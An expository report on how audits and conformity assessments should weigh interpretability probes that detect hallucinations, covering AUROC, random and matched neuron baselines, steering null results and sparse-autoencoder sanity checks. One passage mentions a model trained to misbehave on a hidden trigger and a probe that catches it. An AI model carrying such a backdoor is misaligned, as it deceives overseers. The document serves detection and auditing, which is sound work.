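# Evidence standards for interpretability detectors in AI audit and conformity assessment

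## What interpretability detectors claim and what an audit asks of them

An interpretability detector is a classifier that uses selected internal parts of an AI model to predict whether a behaviour or property is present. Researchers have built detectors for hallucinations (fluent but false answers), planted backdoors and other behaviours that are hard to judge from a model's output alone. This makes detectors attractive to people who have to vouch for an AI system, such as a company filing documents with a regulator or an auditor testing that company's statements. A detector's value as evidence depends on what its makers claim about it, and the same experiment can support one claim while undermining another.

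In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built separate hallucination detectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open general-purpose language model, and three medical models of similar size. Each model is given a medical exam question. As it begins its answer, a small classifier uses numbers from inside the network to estimate the probability that the answer is a hallucination.

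A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A single layer of the Llama model has 14,336 neurons. An internal unit is any part of a network that an analyst can select and measure. Neurons are the simplest kind, and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, are another. A classifier trained on activations is called a probe. It is usually linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the activations.

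Single neurons are hard to label because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Many analysts therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons that correspond to one concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. A medical alarm could monitor features instead of neurons. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found features for whether a model has information about a given person or thing. These features influence whether the model answers or declines. Identifying a circuit is more ambitious. A circuit is a subset of components and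 their connections that is supposed to produce the behaviour.

### From labelled answers to an alarm

Building a detector starts with labelled answers. Vankadaru and colleagues ran each model on about 21,000 questions from four medical datasets and labelled each answer as correct or hallucinated; 20.8% of the Llama model's answers were labelled hallucinated. Free-form text is harder to label because it has no answer key. Obeso and colleagues had a large language model with web search check the names, dates and citations in long answers. A human checker agreed with its labels on 84% of a sample of 50. When the team planted 904 known errors in Wikipedia passages, the model caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. A detector trained on such labels also learns their mistakes, and testing it against more labels of the same kind won't reveal them.

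The next step is to collect the activations, which requires choosing a layer, a position in the text, and a measure. Vankadaru and colleagues tried both the raw activation and a contribution score, which multiplies a neuron's output by the strength of its connection to the rest of the network and divides the result by the size of the whole layer's output. Detectors built on the two measures scored almost the same.

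Then the analyst selects units. The team ranked neurons by how well each one, alone, separated hallucinated from correct answers, and kept the top *k*. The yardstick was AUROC, which also serves for whole detectors. Pick one hallucinated answer and one correct answer at random: AUROC is the probability that the hallucinated one gets the higher score. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. With *n*₁ hallucinated and *n*₀ correct answers, rank all the scores from lowest to highest and let *R*₁ be the sum of the ranks of the hallucinated ones. Then

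$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{R_1 - n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1 n_0}.$$

Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucinated answers have ranks 5 and 3, so *R*₁ is 8 and the AUROC is (8 − 3)/6, or 0.83. This means the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. A neuron that is less active during hallucinations is as useful as one that is more active, so neurons are ranked by the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever is larger.

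An analyst can also select neurons by fitting a classifier to all of them at once, with a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero, and keeping those with nonzero weights. For the Llama model, this left 3,046 neurons. The team also selected the layer, by fitting a probe at every layer and reporting the best one.

Choosing units raises two problems. First, a good score for the chosen units doesn't show that the choice mattered. Testing that requires running the same test on randomly drawn units (a random baseline), or on random units that share properties such as layer and typical activation with the chosen ones (a matched baseline). *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists missing null baselines among the field's known pitfalls. Second, a slightly different selection method can pick different units. The raw and contribution measures detect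 equally well, but their top-50 lists have almost no neurons in common, and the detector's score doesn't show this.

Fitting the classifier is the easy part. The probe gives each selected unit a weight, adds up the weighted activations and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b),$$

where **h** holds the activations, **w** the weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the S-shaped logistic function.

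A detector used as an alarm also needs a threshold for flagging an answer. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so it doesn't show how the detector performs at the chosen one. Three other measures do. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, the false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. The Llama detector has the highest AUROC of the four, 0.863. Out of 1,000 answers, about 208 are hallucinated, and a threshold low enough to catch 90% of those catches 187. But precision at that threshold is only 41%, so the detector flags about 450 answers, including roughly 265 of the 792 correct ones, which is a false-positive rate of 33%. If the hospital accepts catching only half the hallucinations, the false-positive rate drops to about 9%.

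Precision can also mislead. At 90% recall, the detector for Meditron-7B, one of the medical models, reaches 74% precision, which Vankadaru and colleagues rank among the best results. But its false-positive rate works out to about 40%, worse than the Llama detector's. Its precision is high because 56% of Meditron's answers were hallucinated.

In the last step, analysts fit the probe on one part of the data, the training split, and test it on data not used for fitting, the test split. The medical study used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the cases into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been used for testing, and averages the five scores. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines which cases go in which part. Vankadaru and colleagues fixed one seed. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable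 from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probe scores averaged over three seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.025. This suggests that the score is stable, but it doesn't show whether a selection step would pick the same units each time. Barez and colleagues want probing studies to report how stable their findings are across both seeds and splits.

Held-out cases can also resemble the training cases too closely. A detector for the Llama model trained on one set of entrance-exam questions scores 0.859 on that dataset but 0.630 on expert-labelled questions about research abstracts. Pooling datasets can also make a probe look more skilled than it is, because error rates differ between datasets. Meditron hallucinated on 74% of the US licensing-exam questions and on under 5% of a large set of automatically generated ones. Based on the published counts, a rule that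 ranked questions only by their dataset's error rate would reach an AUROC of about 0.77. Meditron's probe reached 0.796, so much of its apparent skill may come from recognising the type of question. For the Llama model, the same rule reaches about 0.67 against the probe's 0.863, so question type could account for much less of that probe's performance.

### Three claims, and how they come apart

A detection claim is that the detector's output predicts the behaviour on new cases. A localization claim is that the named units, rather than others, carry the behaviour. An intervention claim is that changing the named units changes the behaviour more than changing comparable units does. The three are easy to confuse because a sentence like "we found the hallucination neurons" can be read as making all of them.

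The evidence supports the detection claim for the Llama detector, at least on questions like those it was trained on. The localization claim is poorly supported, because 500 random neurons from the same layer scored 0.859, against 0.863 for the main probe. The intervention claim also fails, as far as anyone has tested it. Across the four models, Vankadaru and colleagues found that steering the selected neurons moved the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. None of their 16 model–dataset comparisons showed a significant advantage for targeted steering. Some of those comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinated cases, and the team steered only one layer at a time, so a broader intervention might still succeed.

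The other combinations are also possible. In the same study, hand-picked neurons beat random ones when fewer than about 50 were chosen. Someone could therefore have decent grounds for saying that 20 particular neurons carry more of the signal than others, even if a detector built on them was too weak to use and nobody had shown that altering them changes an answer. A neuron that helps the model parse any question would fire equally for right and wrong answers, making it useless to a detector and a poor candidate for where hallucination is located, yet switching it off would make the answers worse. A sound intervention result may also concern a related behaviour. Vankadaru and colleagues point out that the strongest causal finding of the earlier H-Neurons study was about over-compliance, not factual error.

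The gap between reading and changing also appears outside medicine. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven models using 500 trivia questions, then pushed each model's activations along the direction its probe had found. They tried six strengths per model, and no wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations. They accept that their experiment can't distinguish between two explanations: the direction may only accompany hallucination, or the push may have been the wrong size in the wrong place. They also found that in the five largest models, the model's confidence in its own output detected errors better than the probe did. A detection claim can therefore be true and still give no reason to look inside the model, unless the user needs a warning before the first word appears, which a probe can give but output confidence can't.

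### Audit, conformity assessment and the detector's job

An audit is an examination against stated criteria that leads to a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The criteria can come from the company's own policy, from law or from industry practice. If the supplier of the medical alarm claims it catches 90% of hallucinated answers, an auditor can test that claim and report whether it is true.

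A conformity assessment is a legal procedure that shows whether a product meets the requirements the law sets for it. The provider needs a successful result before selling the product. Under the EU AI Act, the provider carries out the procedure itself in some cases. In others, a notified body does, which is an organisation that an EU member state has designated for the purpose. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) calls the notified body's work a form of external audit. In other audits, the auditor and client can agree on what to examine, but the law fixes the criteria of a conformity assessment.

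Evidence for either purpose has to hold up when a second auditor checks it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the premise that an audit requires two auditors to reach the same conclusion, and *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) adds the assurance profession's requirement that evidence be sufficient and appropriate to the conclusion. If two auditors each rebuilt the medical alarm, they might agree closely on how many hallucinations it catches but list almost entirely different neurons. Whether that counts as agreement depends on which of three roles the detector had.

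A provider might use a detector's findings to describe its system. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must set out the system's general logic, among other things, and the provider might make a localization claim there, such as that hallucinations arise in a certain group of neurons. If the provider writes that those neurons cause the hallucinations, it is also making an intervention claim, and a high AUROC supports neither claim.

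A detector could be a safeguard that runs as part of the product. Obeso and colleagues built a version that monitors each token and, once a score crosses the threshold, stops the answer and replaces it with an admission of ignorance. The detection claim matters here, at the chosen threshold and on the questions that real users ask. On long medical prompts that it had not trained on, their linear probe for the Llama model caught 58% of hallucinated items at a 10% false-positive rate. Stopping answers often enough to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also lost about half of the correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues consider impractical. A safeguard that edits activations would also need the intervention claim.

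An assessor could instead use the detector to test somebody else's model. Brundage and colleagues list activations and other model internals among the things a company might open to its auditors. Barez and colleagues describe a probe of this sort for a model that its makers had trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. The probe picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. An assessor using this probe relies on a detection claim and doesn't need to establish which units carry the signal. A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one, however, because low probe accuracy doesn't show that a property is absent from the model. Barez and colleagues list judging a model's safety from probing results as an inappropriate use of the method.

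## Comparing selected neurons with random neurons

The idea that a small group of neurons can predict hallucinations comes largely from one study, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to predict hallucinations in six language models, and that these neurons did much better than randomly chosen ones. Vankadaru and colleagues later made the same kind of comparison in medical question answering and found almost no difference between selected and random neurons. The two results conflict on whether the signal is concentrated in a few neurons.

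### The H-Neurons study

Gao and colleagues had each model answer general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset ten times each. They kept only questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, until they had 1,000 of each. This filter removes lucky guesses and one-off slips. GPT-4o then marked the words in each answer that carried the factual claim, so that the team could measure neuron activity at those words and not at filler such as "The answer is".

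They measured each neuron with CETT, the contribution score that Vankadaru and colleagues later borrowed:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\,\mathbf{w}_j\rVert_2}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_t\rVert_2}.$$

Here *z* is the activation of neuron *j* at token *t*, **w** is the vector of that neuron's output weights, **h** is the output of the whole layer, and double bars mean the length of a vector. A neuron with an activation of 2 and weights of length 0.5, in a layer whose output has length 20, scores 1/20, or 0.05. The scores in a layer needn't add up to 1, because contributions can cancel. The score also ignores the sign of a contribution, so a neuron that pushed the output one way on true answers and equally hard the other way on false ones would get the same score on both.

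Each answer yields two lists of scores, one averaged over the answer words and one averaged over everything else. Only lists from the answer words of hallucinated answers count as positive examples; all others, including those from the answer words of correct answers, are negative. This labeling discourages the classifier from picking neurons that are active whenever the model makes a factual claim, true or false.

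The team then fitted a logistic regression to all the neurons at once with an L1 penalty, which means minimising

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|,$$

where *y* is the label, *p* the predicted probability of a hallucination and θ the weight on each neuron. The first part measures how badly the predictions fit. The second part adds a cost of λ for every unit of weight, so a neuron keeps a weight of zero unless using it would improve the fit by more than that. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons. Gao and colleagues chose λ by searching for the value with the best sum of two numbers: accuracy on held-out answers, and the model's own score on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The size of the final set is therefore partly a result of what they decided to optimise.

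Anyone rebuilding the detector would find two inconsistencies in the paper. The main text defines H-neurons as all neurons with a nonzero weight, while the methods section includes only those with a positive weight. The formula for the labels assigns 1 to correct answers, but the surrounding text assigns 1 to hallucinated ones. The second inconsistency is probably a mistake, but an auditor working from the paper alone would have to guess what was intended.

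For the random baseline, the team trained linear classifiers on randomly chosen neurons, equal in number to the selected ones. They tested both kinds of classifier on one fresh answer to each question from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and a set of questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. The table gives accuracy in percent, with random neurons before the slash and selected neurons after it.

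| Model | Neurons used, per thousand | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 61.7 / 78.4 | 56.1 / 71.5 | 59.4 / 75.5 | 80.9 / 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 61.1 / 81.0 | 56.8 / 71.3 | 52.8 / 69.5 | 57.4 / 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 62.0 / 76.9 | 59.7 / 70.7 | 56.0 / 71.0 | 56.9 / 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 65.2 / 83.6 | 58.5 / 68.6 | 61.8 / 72.0 | 58.2 / 95.9 |
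| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 56.1 / 70.1 | 53.0 / 63.3 | 52.9 / 66.0 | 50.6 / 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 68.4 / 82.7 | 58.9 / 67.2 | 66.9 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 96.7 |

The selected neurons outperform random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and in 21 of them by more than ten points. On TriviaQA the average lead is about 16 points, and for Gemma-3-27B it is 18.4 (83.6% against 65.2%). These large gaps also hold on biomedical questions not used in training.

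On invented entities, the selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B reach 43.1% accuracy, against 50.6% for random ones, so the table doesn't fully support Gao and colleagues' summary that selected neurons do better across all models and settings. If that test set has equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful answers, accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated answers flagged and the share of faithful answers not flagged. An accuracy of 43.1% then means that the detector flagged faithful answers about 14 percentage points more often than hallucinated ones.

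The reversal could be noise, since the paper gives no error bars for the table, but similar reversals appear elsewhere. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors on a similar score in five models and tested them across six subjects, including law, finance and code. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 on the training subject to 0.563 on the others, and one model's detector, trained on code questions, scored 0.210 on moral questions, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Someone who bought the Llama detector to catch invented drug names would care more about the reversed result than about the other 23 in the table.

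Gao and colleagues report one accuracy per cell for the random-neuron baseline. They do not report the number of random draws, the spread in accuracy between draws, or whether the random neurons came from the same layers as the selected ones.

To test what the selected neurons do, they also multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 and measured how often the model accepted false premises, followed misleading context, dropped a correct answer when the user objected, or complied with harmful requests. All four rates generally rose with the factor, with dips for some models. But they don't report scaling random neurons by the same factors. Without that comparison, the result is suggestive but doesn't establish an intervention claim.

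### The medical study's sweep over set size

Vankadaru and colleagues asked the same question with a different design. They varied *k*, the number of neurons the probe could use, at each model's best layer. At each *k*, they compared the top-ranked neurons with random subsets from the same layer, and plotted the mean and the middle 90% range for the random subsets.

Selected neurons did better than random neurons when the probe used fewer than about 50. The lead shrank quickly after that, and by about 300 neurons the two performed equally well. Both kept improving slightly until somewhere between 300 and 750 neurons, then got worse. The table shows the AUROC at the best layer, including results for a probe that used the whole layer and an L1 probe that selected its own neurons.

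| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | L1 probe (neurons kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.804 (3,806) |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.800 (1,619) |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.766 (1,767) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.854 (3,046) |

Probes on every random set of 500 neurons outperform a probe on the whole layer the neurons were drawn from. The full-layer probe fits a good deal of noise because it has nearly as many weights as training examples. BioMistral's layer has 14,336 neurons, and each cross-validation fold leaves about 17,000 answers for training.

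The selected neurons do keep a small lead, between 0.002 and 0.007 with raw activations and between 0.008 and 0.013 with CETT. The published intervals give little reason to put weight on a lead of that size: for three of the four models, the random score lies inside the 95% confidence interval of the selected one. (Overlap of this sort doesn't prove equality, because both scores come from the same answers and much of their error is shared.)

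Why random neurons catch up is easiest to see in a toy calculation. Suppose every neuron carries the same weak signal, with hallucinated answers 0.3 standard deviations higher than correct ones on average, and suppose the neurons' noise has a slight correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination of *k* neurons then separates the two groups by

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{k \times 0.3^2}{1 + (k-1)\times 0.04}}$$

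standard deviations, and for bell-shaped scores the AUROC follows from *D*. One neuron alone gets 0.58. Ten get 0.72, 50 get 0.81 and 300 get 0.85, and no number of further neurons can lift the result above 0.86, because the shared noise never averages out. The numbers are invented, but the curve rises and flattens much as the random sets do.

The real activations seem to have this sort of redundancy. A detector that used only the single direction along which activations varied most scored between 0.76 and 0.79 in all four models. The top 50 neurons also changed almost completely between the token positions the team compared. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons that two lists share divided by the number in either, was at most 0.032. The overall pattern of activity across the top 500 stayed similar, at 0.86 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. Vankadaru and colleagues read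 this as one stable signal that different neurons express at different moments. That may well be right, but they give a random comparison only for the overlap, not for the pattern similarity. If one direction dominates a layer, any two large groups of its neurons will probably look alike.

### Steering against random controls

For the intervention tests, the team pushed activations at a single layer while the model answered questions from a held-out fifth of the data. The targets were the neurons with the highest CETT scores, the direction of greatest variation, and the direction from the average correct answer to the average hallucinated one. The controls were random neurons, unrelated directions, and a push of zero strength.

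The 95% interval for the selected neurons' advantage over random ones runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096. The data are therefore consistent with no advantage or a very small one, and rule out anything much above 0.01. Increasing the steering strength also had no clear effect on correctness, with a slope of −0.0045 and an interval from −0.033 to 0.020.

None of the 16 model–dataset comparisons gave a significant result, but some had so little data that one was unlikely. The team used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where targeted steering and the control gave different results. Under the Holm correction, the smallest of the 16 p-values had to be about 0.003 or lower. An exact version of the test needs at least ten such questions to reach that threshold, even if all of them favour the same side. The Llama model hallucinated on 89 of the automatically generated questions, so the test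 share, a fifth of the data, would contain about 18 hallucinated answers. Targeted steering would have had to fix more than half of them, with the control fixing none. Most of the evidence for the null result therefore comes from the exam datasets, which have hundreds of hallucinated answers in the test share.

Vaddi and Vaddi got a similar null result with neurons selected by an L1 probe across all layers. In three models, they scaled the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 on 200 held-out questions per subject. Switching the selected neurons off changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and scaling random neurons changed it by about zero.

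In other studies, selected neurons had much larger effects than random ones. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes 5,228 neurons, about 1.1% of a model's total, that respond to grammatical categories. Disabling them changed the category of the next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% when equal numbers of random neurons were disabled in each layer. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), shifting random neurons damaged performance in a language about 1% as much as shifting the selected neurons. Comparison with random neurons can therefore identify neurons that matter when a behaviour depends on them, which makes the ties on factual hallucination harder to blame on the use of a random control.

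### Whether the two studies conflict

For small sets, the two studies mostly agree. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) counts 348,160 neurons in Gemma-3-4B, so the 0.10 per thousand selected there is about 35 neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so its 0.02 per thousand is about nine. Both set sizes fall in the range where selected neurons also beat random ones in the medical sweep. The Llama model appears in both studies, and its results are compatible, since nine selected neurons can beat nine random ones even if 500 random neurons do as well as any selection.

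Set size explains the Mistral-7B result less well. Gao and colleagues selected 0.35 per thousand of its neurons, or about 160. Random sets of that size in the medical study had closed most of the gap with selected sets, yet on TriviaQA the selected set beats the random one by 16.7 points. Architecture is unlikely to explain the difference, because BioMistral, where 500 random neurons come within 0.002 of the best selection, is a further-trained version of a Mistral model.

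The choice of layers may better explain the difference. H-neurons can come from anywhere in the network, and 160 random neurons spread over 32 layers average five per layer, many of them in places that may carry little signal. Vankadaru and colleagues drew all their random neurons from the layer where detection worked best, which they had found by using the labels, so their random sets also benefited from the most useful part of the search. The tie between their selected and random neurons shows that the choice of 500 neurons within that layer hardly matters, but it doesn't show how much the choice of layer matters.

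The two teams also read the neurons at different moments. Gao and colleagues averaged over the words that stated the answer, when the answer was already settled, while the medical probe read a single position as the answer began. Their labels also differ, because Gao and colleagues trained on questions that the model got right or wrong ten times out of ten, which gives cleaner contrasts than scoring one answer to each exam question. One team reported accuracy at a fixed threshold and the other reported AUROC, so the sizes of the gaps between selected and random neurons aren't comparable.

 

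The studies are compatible for sets of a few dozen neurons, but the evidence is inconclusive for larger sets. The missing experiment is a test of random sets of different sizes in Gao and colleagues' own pipeline. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) includes a similar test for a different purpose, measuring how many random neurons have to be disabled to break a model as badly as disabling a small selected set does. A test for detection would measure how many random neurons it takes to match the 160 selected ones in Mistral-7B. If it took 200, selection would only slightly reduce the number of neurons needed, while a result of 20,000 would make the selection an important finding.

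### What a matched baseline holds fixed

A random baseline supports a claim about particular neurons only if the random and selected sets differ in nothing but which neurons they contain. The sets must therefore be the same size, as they are in both studies. But reporting results at a single size can mislead in either direction. In the medical sweep, the selected neurons appeared special at *k* = 20 but not at *k* = 500.

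The random set should also have the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set. Otherwise, the selected neurons may do better only because middle layers carry more signal than early ones. Cavus and colleagues matched their controls this way when they repeated the H-Neurons study. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* uses a stricter version, replacing each selected neuron with a random one from the same layer and weight matrix.

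Activation scale is harder to match. A neuron that is almost always inactive can't help a detector much, so a random set full of such neurons is a weak baseline. Scale also affects the L1 penalty. A neuron whose values are ten times larger needs a weight only a tenth as big to have the same effect, so its penalty is a tenth as large unless the analyst first puts all neurons on a common scale. Scale affects interventions more directly, because zeroing a very active neuron removes more from the network than zeroing a less active one.

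*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shifts each random neuron by the same number of its own standard deviations as a selected one. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026), which compares model features with brain recordings, pairs each selected feature with a control that has a similar firing rate and average activation. Two of the seven brain networks in that study had no good match. The selected features for those networks were between 1.57 and 7.04 times as active as their controls, and the main analysis excluded both networks. Excluding them was right because a poorly matched control is worse than a gap in the results.

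The selected neurons and each random set should be tested with the same type of classifier, fitted separately to each set after a search over the same settings. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) points out that a probe's accuracy on its top-ranked neurons reflects both how good the ranking is and how good the probe is. The paper addresses this by combining the probe from one method with the ranking from another.

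The threshold is also part of the tuning, and it may have inflated the gaps in the H-Neurons table. Gao and colleagues' training scheme produces one positive example for every three negatives, because each answer supplies two lists of scores and only the list for a hallucinated answer's own words counts as positive. A weak classifier trained on that mix will give most cases a probability below one half. Tested at a threshold of one half on equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, it will label nearly every answer correct and score close to 50%, even if it ranks the answers fairly well. If the random sets went through the same training, some of their poor accuracy could come from the threshold rather than a lack of signal. Reporting AUROC for both sets would settle this.

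Access to labels is the subtlest of these conditions. Choosing neurons is a form of training, so the analyst has to repeat the selection within each training split, using only that split's labels. If the analyst ranks neurons on all the labelled answers before setting some aside for testing, the test labels influence the selection. This always favours the selected neurons over the random ones, so when nobody knows how careful the analyst was, a tie between the two sets is more convincing than a win for the selected set.

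A separate control is to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole selection. If the resulting "hallucination neurons" are just as predictive, the detector has not found a real signal. A detector can easily pass this test and still predict no better than random neurons, as the medical probes probably would.

### How many random draws are enough

One random set may be unusually good or bad, so an analyst should draw many. Let *R* be the number of random sets and *b* the number that do at least as well as the selected set. The p-value is

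$$p = \frac{1+b}{R+1}.$$

If selection were no better than random choice, the selected set would be equally likely to take any of the *R* + 1 places in a ranking with the *R* random sets. The probability *p* that *b* or fewer random sets match or beat it would then be (1 + *b*)/(*R* + 1). If three of 199 random sets match or beat the selected set, *p* is 4/200, or 0.02.

With 19 draws, the p-value can't go below 1/20, or 0.05, even if no random set does as well as the selected neurons. With 20 draws it can reach 0.048, and with a single draw it can't go below 0.5. Getting below 0.01 requires at least 100 draws.

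The simpler fraction *b*/*R* is wrong. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found it throughout published genetics research, where it produced p-values of zero, which stay at zero after any correction for multiple testing. With 20 draws, a test that rejects when *b*/*R* is at most 0.05 gives a false alarm 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out when the corrected formula is exact, and notes that the formula amounts to counting the original result as one of the draws.

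Running more comparisons requires more random draws. With 16 comparisons, the Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/16, which takes at least 319 draws. Vaddi and Vaddi ran 60 significance tests on their detectors, with only 20 label shuffles each, and reported that 57 stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests. The formula above can't produce that result, because their correction requires the 57 smallest p-values to be at most 0.0475, and 20 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.0476. Their finding that detectors transfer badly between subjects is unaffected, because they tested it separately with 10,000 shuffles.

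A small *R* is hard to justify for detection, because the analyst can store the activations once and then fit a few hundred small classifiers. Interventions take more compute, because the analyst has to run the model again for each random set. The language-neuron study used three random seeds, which can't give a p-value below 0.25 on their own, so its main evidence is an effect about a hundred times larger than the control's. Testing several models can also make up for few draws. Even if each H-Neurons figure came from one random set, selected neurons that were no better than random ones would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning on TriviaQA in all six models.

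However, a p-value does not measure the size of a lead. With enough answers and enough draws, BioMistral's 0.808 could prove reliably better than 0.807, but the difference still wouldn't matter to anyone using the detector. The gap and the spread of the random scores should be reported with the p-value.

### What a win and a tie mean

If selected and random neurons perform equally well, the detection claim still holds. The medical probe for BioMistral separates hallucinated from correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.81 whichever 500 neurons it reads, so the choice of neurons doesn't matter to a user who wants a warning. The result is even somewhat reassuring, because a detector that works with almost any neurons in a layer doesn't depend on finding exactly the right ones.

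A tie between selected and random neurons leaves almost no support for the localization claim at that set size. If 500 random neurons do as well as the 500 selected ones, the selection doesn't show where the hallucination signal is, beyond the layer. A developer can still report that layer 17 of BioMistral contains a readable signal, but naming the neurons would only make that statement look more precise. A tie at 500 doesn't rule out a real difference at 20, so anyone who claims to have located a behaviour in particular neurons should give the set size.

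If the selected neurons beat random ones, the result supports the detection claim by showing that a small detector that takes little compute can do what would otherwise take more neurons. It also gives the localization claim its first real support, because the selected neurons carry more of the signal than typical neurons do. It doesn't show that they are the only ones that do. If 1,000 neurons in a layer of 14,336 carry an equally strong signal, a random set of ten will contain fewer than one of them on average, so ten neurons selected from the 1,000 will beat nearly every random set. But any other ten from the 1,000 would have done just as well, and there are more than 10²³ such sets. A random baseline almost never draws one of these equally good sets, so it can't reveal that they exist. Repeating the selection on different data can reveal them.

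## Baselines for features learned by sparse autoencoders

An analyst who doubts that a chosen set of neurons is special can compare it with other neurons from the same network. The analyst can likewise compare features learned by a sparse autoencoder with random features from the same dictionary, matched by the same rules, but this tests only the choice of features. Unlike neurons, these features exist only because someone trained the autoencoder, which might produce convincing features from almost anything. The comparison would not reveal that, so the autoencoder needs a separate test.

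A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the model's activations **x** into a list of feature activations *z*, nearly all of them zero. The decoder stores one direction **d** for each feature and rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j.$$

Training a sparse autoencoder brings its reconstructions as close as possible to the model's original activations while keeping few features active. The usual measure of success is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Training does not reward a feature for matching a concept that the model uses. Analysts hope for a match because many believe that each activation is a sum of a few concept directions.

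### Reconstruction and recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this hope on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each activation by summing about 20 of them. They then trained four common types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, to match how the data was generated.

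When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3, counting a match as a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, found 99.9% of the directions. It was therefore possible to find the directions, and explained variance did not reveal that the other three types had failed to do so.

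In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This is a problem for an auditor, who may be looking for a rare behaviour.

### Random feature directions

Nobody knows the right features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built dictionaries that could be only partly trained and checked whether the standard tests could distinguish them from fully trained ones. Most of the work used one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with 73,728 features per dictionary.

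In the frozen-decoder dictionary, every feature direction stays at its random starting value and only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder dictionary, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature stay random, while the activation threshold and the decoder learn. In the soft-frozen dictionary, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

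The interpretability test has a language model describe a feature from passages that activate it. A second model uses the description to predict which of 100 other passages activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately a classifier can sort the texts using that feature alone. The causal editing test replaces feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts, such as the language spoken there, unchanged. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the other facts.

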